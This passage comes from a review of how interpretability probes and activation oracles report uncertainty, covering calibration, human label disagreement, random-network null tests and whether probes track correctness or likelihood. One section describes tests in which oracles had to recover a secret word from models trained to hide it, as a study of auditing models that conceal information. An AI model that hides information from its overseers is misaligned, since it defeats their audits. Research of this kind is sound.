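The 90% target explains this. Conformal prediction drops any label with a p of 0.1 or less, and about a tenth of correct labels fall below that level however good the probe is. On the city dataset the probe makes few mistakes, so dropping a correct label usually leaves an empty set. In the word dataset, about 41% of the statements are invented, and the probe gets 97% of these right. These easy statements offset its mistakes on the real ones and bring its accuracy over the whole dataset to about 90%, so it meets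 the target without abstaining.

A researcher could reduce this problem by calibrating each label separately, so that true statements must meet the target on their own. The probe would then have to return two labels for some real words. Choosing α to suit each dataset would also help. But an abstention rate reported without the probe's error rate shows very little about how much the probe has failed to learn.

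### How good are the probabilities of correctness probes?

A well-calibrated probability can often replace a refusal, because a user can ignore any answer whose probability is below a chosen threshold. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tests how well calibrated such a probability can be. Its main probe reads the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to forecast news events, and estimates how likely each forecast is to be correct. The forecaster also outputs a stated confidence. Eternis, which built the forecaster, wrote the paper with Goodfire, an interpretability company.

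On 3,020 forecasts for 302 questions, the expected calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were right only 70% of the time. But the AUROC was almost the same, 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence, so the probe was no better at separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones.

The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of forecasts marked right or wrong, while the stated confidence was not corrected in this way. Since the two had nearly equal AUROC, a simple remapping of the stated numbers might have closed much of the gap. The paper reports such a remapping on competition mathematics, using a language model trained to state calibrated confidence. The remapped confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe, though the probe had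 the higher AUROC. The forecasting probe also appears to have been chosen from 756 combinations of layer, design and reading position, scored on the same 302 questions, which may make its result look slightly better than it should.

The probes' advantage varied between models. For two general-purpose language models, the probes had calibration errors of 0.054 and 0.102, while the models' stated confidence had errors of 0.287 and 0.255. Among the probes, those that took a learned weighted average of the tokens separated right forecasts from wrong ones well but were persistently overconfident, while those based on how the activations vary together were better calibrated.

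The forecasting probe was less well calibrated on news sources outside its training data, though still better calibrated than the stated confidence. On Sky Sports questions its calibration error was 0.064, against 0.089 for the stated confidence, and on Al Jazeera questions it was 0.140, against 0.178. A user would see only the probabilities, with no warning that the questions came from a new source.

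A low calibration error can also be misleading, because a probe that does little better than guessing can easily get one. The paper therefore relies more on the Brier score to compare its probes.

### Confidence in a description of activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. It can name things that no one trained a probe to detect, but its answers normally include no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares several ways to add one.

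The test used language models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. An oracle received the activations of such a model and had to name the word. Four oracles each answered 6,000 questions covering 20 secret words. When they answered freely, they were right between 22% and 43% of the time.

| Source of confidence | AUROC across the four oracles | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
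| Number that the oracle writes | 0.40 to 0.53 | 0.56 to 0.78 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.07 to 0.43 |
| Direct scoring of the 20 possible words | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher scores, on average, when it was wrong. For the secret word "blue", an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but 75% of its samples agreed on the right answer and only 10% on the wrong one.

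The oracles' outputs did contain some information about their reliability. When Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles for one of five confidence labels, from "very low" to "very high", the most likely label was nearly always "very high". But the probability of that label tended to be higher when the answer was right.

Agreement depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the samples vary, so it isn't automatically a probability. For one oracle, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.33, because the oracle repeated both right and wrong answers more often. Five labelled secret words were enough to choose a good temperature for the others.

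Scoring the 20 possible words directly gave the best AUROC and raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%. When the oracles answered freely, nearly all their wrong answers were outside the list, often generic words such as "secret" or "password". But direct scoring always returns a word from the list, and the correct word was on it in every test. If the correct word were missing, the oracle would still return one of the others, much as a binary truth probe must label a claim about an invented city "true" or "false". Torrielli and colleagues didn't test whether the oracle's confidence would drop in that case, which matters most to an auditor who doesn't know in advance what a model is hiding.

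## Can repeated human judgements separate a fuzzy concept from a missing one?

Repeated human judgements can show that a concept is fuzzy and that the model has lost little information about it, but they are weaker evidence that a concept is missing. If several people label each input, a researcher can compare their disagreement with the probe's uncertainty. If the two match, the representation has lost almost no information about the concept. If the probe is more uncertain than the people, either the representation has lost some of that information or the probe is poor.

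### The procedure

The information that a representation loses about a label is H(y|a) − H(y|x), the entropy left given the representation minus the entropy left given the input. Repeated labels make it possible to estimate the second term:

1. Ask several people, independently, whether the concept applies to each input.
2. Calculate the entropy of the answers to each input and average it over all inputs. This *human entropy* estimates H(y|x).
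3. Train a probe on the individual answers and measure its cross-entropy on people's answers to held-out inputs.
4. Subtract the human entropy from the cross-entropy.

Since a probe's expected cross-entropy is never lower than H(y|a),

cross-entropy − H(y|x) ≥ I(y;x|a)

and the result is an upper bound on the information lost. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, uses the same reasoning for classifiers that read the text itself, whose cross-entropy can't fall below the human entropy.

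A gap near zero is good evidence that the representation kept the concept. A large gap is only a reason to try another layer, more examples or a more flexible probe. If none of these closes the gap but a classifier trained on the text does, the representation has probably lost the concept.

The probe has to learn from individual answers because majority votes hide the disagreement. In the divided case above, 80% of people call each word in one half of the list a fruit, and 20% do so for each word in the other half. A probe trained on majority votes might learn to give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead. Its cross-entropy on the individual answers would be 1.34 bits and the apparent loss 0.62 bits, although the representation has lost no information.

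The same effect appears in real networks. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a whole language model, not just a probe, but measured the same difference between cross-entropy and human entropy. The difference was 0.226 after training on majority votes and 0.136 after training on the full spread of answers.

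### Why five raters make the loss look too large

Suppose five people label each word in the merged and divided cases. In the merged case, the model gives the same vector to words with different labels, but people always agree about each word. In the divided case, a word that 80% of people call a fruit gets a unanimous vote from five raters 33% of the time, a four-to-one split 42% of the time and a three-to-two split 26% of the time. These votes have entropies of 0, 0.72 and 0.97 bits, which average only 0.55 bits when weighted by how often each vote occurs.

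| Bits per word | Merged case | Divided case |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the best probe | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| True human entropy | 0 | 0.72 |
| True loss | 0.72 | 0 |
| Human entropy estimated from five raters | 0 | 0.55 |
| Apparent loss | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The procedure still separates the two cases, but it gives a loss of 0.17 bits in the divided case, where there is none. The estimate is too low on average for every divided word, so adding words doesn't correct it. Adding raters raises it, from 0.44 bits with three raters to 0.71 with fifty.

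Inoshita gives the standard approximation for this bias:

average estimate − true entropy ≈ −(K−1)/(2n ln 2)

where n is the number of raters and K is the effective number of labels. For two labels and five raters, the shortfall is 0.14 bits. Adding it back raises the estimate in the divided case to 0.69. But adding it to every word in the merged case would be wrong, because people use only one label for each of those words. A researcher who corrects only the words with split votes gets 0.65 bits in the divided case and the correct zero in the merged case.

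*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which compares disagreement about text and images, shows the bias in real data. Dropping one of the five votes on each item lowered the measured entropy from 0.468 to 0.430 for text and from 0.538 to 0.495 for images.

For a yes-or-no concept, the Brier score avoids the bias. If a share p of people say yes, the variance of a single answer is p(1−p), which is the lowest expected Brier score any probe can reach on that input. If k of n raters say yes, k(n−k)/(n(n−1)) is an unbiased estimate of this variance, even with two raters. The best probe's Brier score is 0.16 in both the divided and merged cases, but the human variance is 0.16 in the divided case and zero in the merged case, so the difference between score and variance is zero only in the divided case. With 1,000 words and two raters per word, the standard error of the human variance in the divided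 case is less than 0.01.

Judging single inputs takes more raters. Kohli trained models on answers from 3 to 100 raters per item. About 10 raters gave most of the improvement in matching the overall spread of answers, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) similarly finds that about 20 raters are enough for a reasonable estimate of how polarised people are about an item.

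Many datasets fall far short of this. GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", averages 3.4 raters per comment. Inoshita grouped the labels into seven categories and tested a classifier that disagreed with a randomly chosen rater 38.8% of the time. By the simplest estimate, human disagreement makes an error rate of 25.8% unavoidable. A method designed for small samples gives 39.1%, slightly more than the classifier's actual error. Depending on the estimate used, the classifier may therefore have missed a lot or nothing at all. Inoshita's only firm conclusion is that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

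### Images with fifty labels each

CIFAR-10H is one of the best datasets for trying the procedure. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements on 10,000 small photographs. About 51 people chose one of ten categories for each photograph, which is enough answers to keep the bias small.

People agree about most of these pictures, though. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of them an uncertainty score below 0.1. When people disagree, it is often because of the picture quality. Peterson and colleagues chose images of 32 by 32 pixels partly because low resolution makes answers vary. Two people who disagree about whether a blur is a cat or a dog may have the same concept of a cat, so high human entropy wouldn't show that "cat" is fuzzy. The procedure would still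 give the right figure for the information lost, because H(y|x) includes the uncertainty caused by the blur.

No published study seems to have done the full subtraction for a concept probe. Two studies from 2026 come close, one by predicting human disagreement from activations and the other by building disagreement into the model.

### Predicting disagreement from activations

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's activations contain information about which questions divide people. They used 421 four-choice general-knowledge questions and records of how older adults had answered them. At each layer, they trained a linear regression to predict the entropy of the human answers from the last token's activations, and tested it on questions left out of training.

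For Gemma 2 9B, the entropy predicted by a regression on the activations had a Pearson correlation of about 0.6 with the actual entropy at the best layer. The best measure based on the model's output probabilities had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32. The gap isn't a fair measure of how much more information the activations contain, because the two figures are different kinds of correlation and only the regression was fitted to human data.

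The result shows that activations can help to predict human disagreement, but these people disagreed about facts, such as which band Paul McCartney was in, because some knew the answer and others guessed. A regression could do well by detecting obscure topics, which wouldn't help to predict disagreement about whether an olive is a fruit. Entropy also doesn't show which answer most people chose. A word that 80% of people call a fruit has the same entropy as one that 20% call a fruit, so a probe for entropy can't replace a probe for the concept.

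### CREDENCE

CREDENCE is a *concept bottleneck model*, which makes its final prediction only from the probabilities of named concepts. For a restaurant review, the concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) designed it to take its two kinds of uncertainty from different sources.

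Five small classifiers, or *heads*, take the same representation as input, and each gives a probability for every concept. For each concept, the lowest and highest probabilities form an interval, and the variance of all five is the epistemic uncertainty. If the heads give 0.58, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, the interval is 0.58 to 0.75 and the variance is 0.004. A separate head, trained on records of human disagreement, estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

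On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.785 with the measure of human disagreement. The best alternative method reached 0.356, and CREDENCE fell to 0.356 without the separate head. Disagreement among the heads was a poor substitute for disagreement between people, which supports using human data.

However, "disagreement" on CEBaB means the share of raters who answered "unknown", and 52% of all answers were "unknown". If a review doesn't mention noise, every rater may answer "unknown", which counts as maximum disagreement even though they all agree. In one of the paper's examples, the review "Been there many times" gets an aleatoric score of 0.98. The head may largely have learned to detect whether a review mentions a topic. On GoEmotions, the correlation was only 0.20, though the best alternative reached only 0.12.

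In the merged case, the prediction is wrong for one word in five, but both uncertainty measures would be low. With enough training data, all five heads would give a word in the mostly-fruit group a probability of 0.8, so the epistemic uncertainty would be almost zero. The aleatoric estimate would also be almost zero, because people never disagree about these words. A researcher could detect the problem only by noticing that a probability of 0.8 doesn't fit with unanimous raters. In the divided case, the aleatoric estimate would be high, so this comparison can distinguish the two cases.

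On CEBaB, low values for both uncertainties didn't guarantee a good prediction. CREDENCE predicted the review's sentiment correctly 78.8% of the time when both were low, and 85.7% of the time when only the aleatoric uncertainty was high. Merging is one possible cause of these errors, but a linear step from concepts to sentiment could also produce them.

### Careless raters

Careless raters make a sharp concept look fuzzy and can hide a real loss. Suppose one answer in five in the merged case is a random click, so one label in ten is wrong. The human entropy rises from 0 to 0.47 bits, and the best probe's cross-entropy from 0.72 to 0.83 bits. The measured loss therefore falls by half, from 0.72 to 0.36 bits.

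One defence is to include questions with obvious answers. Peterson and colleagues showed people an easy picture after every 20 trials and excluded the 14 participants who got fewer than 75% of these right. Another defence is to estimate how often each rater answers at random. Inoshita's estimates averaged 26% for judgements of irony and 15% for offensiveness. After the correction, the conservative estimates of unavoidable error were almost equal, at 13.9% for irony and 13.7% for offensiveness, although irony had looked more ambiguous beforehand.

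This correction needs a record of who gave each answer, and with only a few raters per item it can't fully separate carelessness from real ambiguity. A careful person with an unusual view may also look careless. A few raters can also change the results. Three of the 21 annotators in *In the Eye of the Beholder* were its authors, and excluding them lowered the entropy for images from 0.538 to 0.469, although part of that drop may come from having fewer votes.

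### Two clear meanings

People may also disagree because they use a word in different senses. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has a blurred boundary. "Fruit" can be ambiguous because a tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook.

Pooling raters' answers can hide a serious loss of information. Suppose half of the raters think like botanists and half like cooks. The botanists say that a tomato is a fruit and rhubarb isn't, and the cooks say the opposite, so both words get a 50/50 vote. Suppose also that the model gives both words the same vector. The entropy of the human answers is 1 bit and the best probe's cross-entropy is also 1 bit, so the measured loss is zero. But no probe could use that vector to tell which of the two is a fruit in either sense. Separate probes for botanists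 and cooks would each show a loss of 1 bit.

Finding such groups requires the same people to judge many items. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, asked 250 students to judge 24 items in each of eight categories. If people use the same criteria and differ only in strictness, one ranking of the items should fit everyone, with each person saying yes to the items above their own cut-off. One ranking won't fit everyone if some people accept darts as a sport but reject hiking, and others do the reverse. Verheyen and Storms compared statistical models that divided the students into one to five groups, each with its own ranking.

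One group of students was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture. Sports, tools, fish and insects needed two groups, and sciences needed three. The groups for sports were almost equal in size, and only one of them ranked darts above hiking. "Fruit" is therefore a reasonable example of a vague concept, at least among these students, who apparently didn't split between the botanical and culinary definitions.

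Sorting people into groups once may not be enough. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) had 60 students judge items in six categories twice, about a month apart, and 73% changed groups for at least one category. Such a model may also miss many meanings. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning, and that people wrongly assume others share theirs. The simplest precaution is to tell raters which meaning to use, though this changes the concept the probe tests.

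### Borderline cases

The procedure is meant to measure disagreement about borderline cases. This disagreement can include lasting differences between people as well as indecision within one person, and asking the same people again helps to separate the two. In the second study by Verheyen and colleagues, students changed 16% of their answers about ordinary categories. Nobody changed their answer about clear members such as goldfish and hammers, which also suggests that the students were paying attention.

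Verheyen and colleagues report that participants in the 1978 study behind the olive figure gave the minority answer 17% of the time and changed their answers 12% of the time. People would have changed at least 17% of their answers if each answer were a fresh random draw from the population's split, and almost none if everyone had a fixed private boundary. The actual 12% lies between these, so some of the disagreement was stable and some was indecision.

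### A boundary that no human group uses

A model may also have a sharp concept that differs from every human one. Suppose a model sorts foods only by whether they are sweet. A fruit probe would be more uncertain than people are, and the procedure would correctly show that the model has lost information about "fruit". But it wouldn't reveal the model's own boundary, because the probe is trained only on human labels. To find that boundary, someone would have to think of probing for sweetness.

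Direct evidence of such boundaries is hard to find. The closest comes from Peterson and colleagues, whose image networks usually chose the same category as people but spread the remaining probability differently. The table gives the cross-entropy between two networks' outputs and the human answers, after different kinds of further training. "Blended images" are mixtures of two pictures, with labels mixed to match. Training on them makes a network less confident without using any human disagreement.

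| Further training | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Single labels | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blended images | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Full spread of human answers | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Blended images helped DenseNet almost as much as human answers did, so its main fault was probably overconfidence. They barely helped PyramidNet, which makes it more likely that PyramidNet divided doubtful pictures differently from people. A stronger test would compare a model's ranking of borderline items with each human group's ranking. For example, a model that confidently ranked oysters above trout as fish would match neither of the groups that Verheyen and Storms found.

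## Does a confident probe show that the model has the concept?

A confident probe doesn't by itself show that the model has the concept. Narrow error bars mean the same procedure would give nearly the same result on another sample. The result may still reflect the wording of the input, a related concept, or information the model never uses.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

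Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from BERT with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe on its activations could partly predict whether a review was positive. Unlike the salmon's signal, this one wasn't noise, because a random network still processes the sentence. It gives each word its own vector, and the average of these vectors keeps a rough record of which words occur. A probe can learn from this record that "terrible" goes with bad reviews, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

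### Four ways for a finding to fail

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. The table applies them to the fruit probe.

| Failure | Example | Do narrow error bars rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Ten training words gave the probe a poor direction | Largely, if they cover the choice of training and test words |
| Poor fit | The probe is linear, but the boundary between fruits and other foods is curved | No |
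| Several explanations fit equally well | Every fruit in the data is sweet and nothing else is, so the probe may detect sweetness | Only if the measure considers both explanations |
| The measured quantity differs from the one claimed | The probe shows that "fruit" is readable, but the researcher claims that the model uses it | No |

Most of the uncertainty measures in the earlier sections address estimation error. A Bayesian posterior can also reveal competing explanations, because it stays spread across all those that fit, but it covers only the explanations the researcher included. Retraining an ordinary probe may give nearly the same direction each time, even if another direction would fit almost as well.

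To check for poor fit, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the *residual risk*, the lowest error that any explanation of the chosen type can reach. In the earlier subject-verb agreement example, the residual risk is 20% for a linear probe and zero for a probe that can multiply the two stored values. A high residual risk doesn't prove poor fit, because a fuzzy concept also produces one.

### A test against random networks

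To find out what training contributed, a researcher can fit the same probe to a *null model*, a comparison system that lacks the learned mechanism. The simplest null model is the same network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues repeat this with B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe gets 74% on the trained network and the researcher tests 20 random networks. If none of them reaches 74%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, the smallest value possible with 20 random networks. If two reach it, p is 3/21, or about 0.14. Like conformal prediction, the test relies on ranks. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would rank first among the 21 only one time in 21. The test is therefore valid for any number B of random networks, and a larger B only allows smaller values of p.

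The 1 in the numerator stands for the trained network itself. Without it, p would be zero whenever no random network matched the observed score, even if the researcher had tried only a few.

Comparing probes across networks differs from a control task, which keeps the network and changes the labels. It also does not measure variation across training samples, because all the networks share the same examples.

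### Sentiment, grammar and geography

Méloux and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 100 random networks. In the first, they probed every layer of BERT for sentiment, using 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At the usual 5% level, that means at each layer at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger set of sentences might have revealed a difference.

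The second experiment used 500 sentences and probed BERT for parts of speech. Only the middle layers scored significantly above the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the identity of each word, and random layers preserve it. A model may well use this information even though it comes from the input. The comparison shows only how much training adds to what a probe can read.

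Testing each layer separately also raises the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. If 12 independent layers each had a 5% chance of passing by accident, at least one would pass 46% of the time. The simplest correction requires a p below 0.0042 for each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks. With 100, the smallest possible p is 0.0099. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network takes fewer random networks, because it is only one test.

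The third experiment probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places given their names. It measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them had random weights.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the random networks varied so little that the difference was about 25 standard deviations by the last layer.

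Every random network had the trained embeddings, so the experiment can't show where the 0.45 comes from. Some of it may come from information the embeddings gained in training, and some from the spelling of names, since endings such as "-ville" are more common in some countries than in others.

Méloux and colleagues suggest trying a task whose answer isn't linearly readable from the input. *Inside the Loop* (2026) uses a task close to this, in which networks have to follow a chain of links from one item to the next. Probes for the items along the chain stayed within 0.008 of chance on an untrained network, so their success on trained networks must come from training. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found more mixed results for arithmetic when it probed transformers for the intermediate steps of extracting one digit from a number. Probes did better on the trained networks, but they could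 already read a substantial amount from some activations before training.

### Which null model to choose

A null model should lack the mechanism being tested but otherwise match the trained model as closely as possible. Comparing the trained model with one whose weights are all random shows what training added. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the layers above them shows what those layers added. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the activations are related to the labels at all, and a BERT with random weights would probably pass that test for sentiment.

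*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, found that comparison with shuffled concept values was too weak a test. The concepts vary smoothly over space and time, as do the networks' activations. Shuffling destroyed this smoothness in the concept values, so every concept passed. The paper therefore used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations for comparison, and required a score above the 95th percentile of the scores from those networks.

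A null can also set too high a threshold. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a null built from random directions with the same spread as a model's activations. In one Qwen model, the 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between such directions was 0.995. Almost no pair of real concept directions could exceed that, so the test could detect almost nothing.

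Méloux and colleagues also list random rotations of the activations as a null that takes little compute. Rotating the activations at the probed layer is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way restores every prediction. Each null score therefore equals the observed score, and p is always 1.

The choice of null can change how many findings pass. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses, of which 40 looked at least partly positive. About 27 of these passed their main null, and fewer than 15 passed a stricter one.

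### When more data can't choose between explanations

A question is *identifiable* if different answers would produce different data. In symbols, for any two explanations θ and θ′,

θ ≠ θ′ ⟹ P_θ ≠ P_θ′

where P_θ is the distribution of the data if θ is true. The merged and divided cases break this rule, because they produce the same pairs of representations and labels.

Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose a researcher wants to know which unit produces the output. Setting either unit alone to 0 leaves every output unchanged, so the other seems to be enough. The explanations "A", "B" and "both" all fit these results perfectly, and repeating the experiments wouldn't separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because "A" and "B" are equally simple.

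A different experiment separates the three explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A, which leaves the one that includes both. Until someone runs such an experiment, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

The same approach works for a probe that may have learned "sweet" instead of "fruit". Testing it on a few lemons and chocolate bars could settle the question, because each fits only one of the two concepts. In large networks, the hard part is knowing which alternatives to test.

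### Information that the model doesn't use

A model can carry information that has no effect on its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of material left over from earlier processing. A random-network test can't detect this, because training may produce information that later layers don't use.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which parts of a language model feed a probe and which drive the model's output. For toxicity and sentiment, removing the parts that fed only the probe never changed the output. For truthfulness, it changed the output 25% of the time. Removing the parts that drove only the output changed the output every time but barely affected the truthfulness probe's score. Some parts did both, and removing them lowered the truthfulness probe's score by 93% and changed the output 67% of the time. A truthfulness probe can therefore depend on some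 activations that affect the model's output and others that don't.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found a similar gap for features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many simpler components. Its statistical check rejected every null feature, but only some of the features it accepted had the expected effect when the researchers removed them.

### Do truth probes only repeat the model's confidence?

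A truth probe might only reproduce the confidence the model already shows in its answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 language models. They asked each model whether a claim was true and recorded the probability of "Yes". On the half of the claims where this probability was furthest from 0.5, they compared how well the probe and the model's probability ranked true claims above false ones. The probe's *edge* is its AUROC minus that of the model's probability.

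| Claims | Confident answers that were wrong | Median edge, mean-difference probe | Median edge, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Short factual statements (Geometry of Truth) | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

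On TruthfulQA the edge was positive for every model and both kinds of probe, so those probes can't merely be reproducing this measure of confidence. Gorbett and colleagues attribute the smaller edges elsewhere to confident answers usually being right, which leaves a probe little to add. This is plausible but doesn't explain why the logistic probe's edge was larger on Geometry of Truth than on RTE, even though confident answers were wrong less than half as often on Geometry of Truth. RTE has only 277 claims, so its probes may have had too little training data.

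Some of the large edges reflect poor outputs more than good probes. For GPT-J, an older model, the logistic probe's edge on Geometry of Truth was 0.54. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the model's own probability must have scored 0.46 or less, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. For Llama-405B, the largest model, the edges ranged from −0.02 to +0.06.

Gorbett and colleagues caution that the test compares one probe with one output, and only on how they rank claims, not on their final verdicts. They add that a positive edge doesn't show that the extra information is about truth, because the probes were trained on labelled claims and could have learned the typical wording of misconceptions.

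How much a probe seems to add depends heavily on how the researcher measures the model's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a very small language model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, while a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964. Most of the information the probe found had also reached the output, where the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.887. The model always answered "YES" only because it had a large bias toward that answer, and correcting for the bias with a single number raised accuracy to 81%. In a model 13 times larger, the probe's lead over the output scores was less than 0.01.

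Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish three situations. If the output scores rank the answers well, the model has the information but its threshold is in the wrong place. If only the probe ranks them well, the information doesn't reach the output. If neither does, there is no sign of linearly readable information. They found the third situation in a task that required tracking an ant along a long path, where the output scores reached 0.54 and the probe reached 0.58.

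Probes tend to add even less over richer baselines. When models wrote free answers, Villuri and colleagues found that ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to information from the output and gained between 0.002 and 0.060 in AUROC. All four confidence intervals were above zero, so even the tiny gains were statistically clear. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe beat the best prompt-based baseline by at most three percentage points, which was within the noise. That paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent.

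### Do probes detect likely answers?

Yu and colleagues propose that probes for correctness, bias and safety mostly detect how likely the model is to give an answer. They define this likelihood as the total probability of all the ways the model could express that answer. In most tests, they estimated it from the model's preferences among multiple-choice options, averaged over different option orders.

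Researchers trained correctness probes on two sets of answer pairs. The model strongly preferred the correct answer in the *aligned* set and the wrong answer in the *conflicting* set. The correct answer was labeled positive in both sets, so a probe that detected correctness itself should have worked whichever set it was trained on.

On new questions, the aligned probes chose the right answer more often than a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability. The conflicting probes did worse than the baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. The conflicting probes had apparently learned to favour unlikely answers. More training pairs of the same kind would have made such a probe more confident without correcting it.

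Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely one as the positive example. These probes still picked the correct answer to 70% to 83% of new science questions, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline. A probe can therefore look like a good detector of correctness just because the model's preferred answers are usually correct.

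The results are strong evidence that likelihood is an easy signal for a probe to find. The activations could still contain separate information about correctness that the probe missed, because a probe tends to use whichever signal best separates its training examples. A more direct test would use equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs, so that likelihood couldn't help the probe. Most of the experiments also used fixed lists of answers, and Yu and colleagues note that open-ended answers are harder to group and count.

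This account could still be right even though probes beat the model's confidence on TruthfulQA. Gorbett and colleagues measured confidence from a single prompt, which gives a noisy estimate of what the model would usually answer, so a probe could beat it by detecting the model's preferred answer more accurately. Comparing the probes with preferences averaged over many prompts would help to test this explanation.

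### Better methods or better statistics?

Some researchers blame these failures on particular methods and expect better ones to fix them. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's flexibility, are statistical remedies introduced one case at a time. In a related complaint from statisticians, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) warns that many findings about the inner workings of models depend on a few examples or on qualitative judgement.

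The objection is stronger when a paper measures something other than what it claims to show. Changing a model's activations and observing its output can show that the model uses a concept, which no p-value for a probe's accuracy can do. The puzzle of units A and B also needed a new experiment rather than more statistics on the old ones. Statistics are still needed to judge whether the new experiment's result is more than chance.

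Another view is that a network implements one particular algorithm, which researchers should look for. Méloux and colleagues don't dispute this, but they argue that identifying the true algorithm requires evidence that rules out other candidates. A third view treats explanations as descriptive statistics. This suits a modest claim, such as "a linear probe can identify fruits from this layer with 90% accuracy", but not the claim that the layer helps the model to recognise fruit.

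Engineers may care only whether a probe is useful. A probe that reliably flags dangerous requests is valuable even if it detects something other than danger. Méloux and colleagues accept this but point out that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it has no baseline or error bars. For example, before installing a probe to catch wrong answers, a company should check whether it could catch as many using ten features of the visible text.
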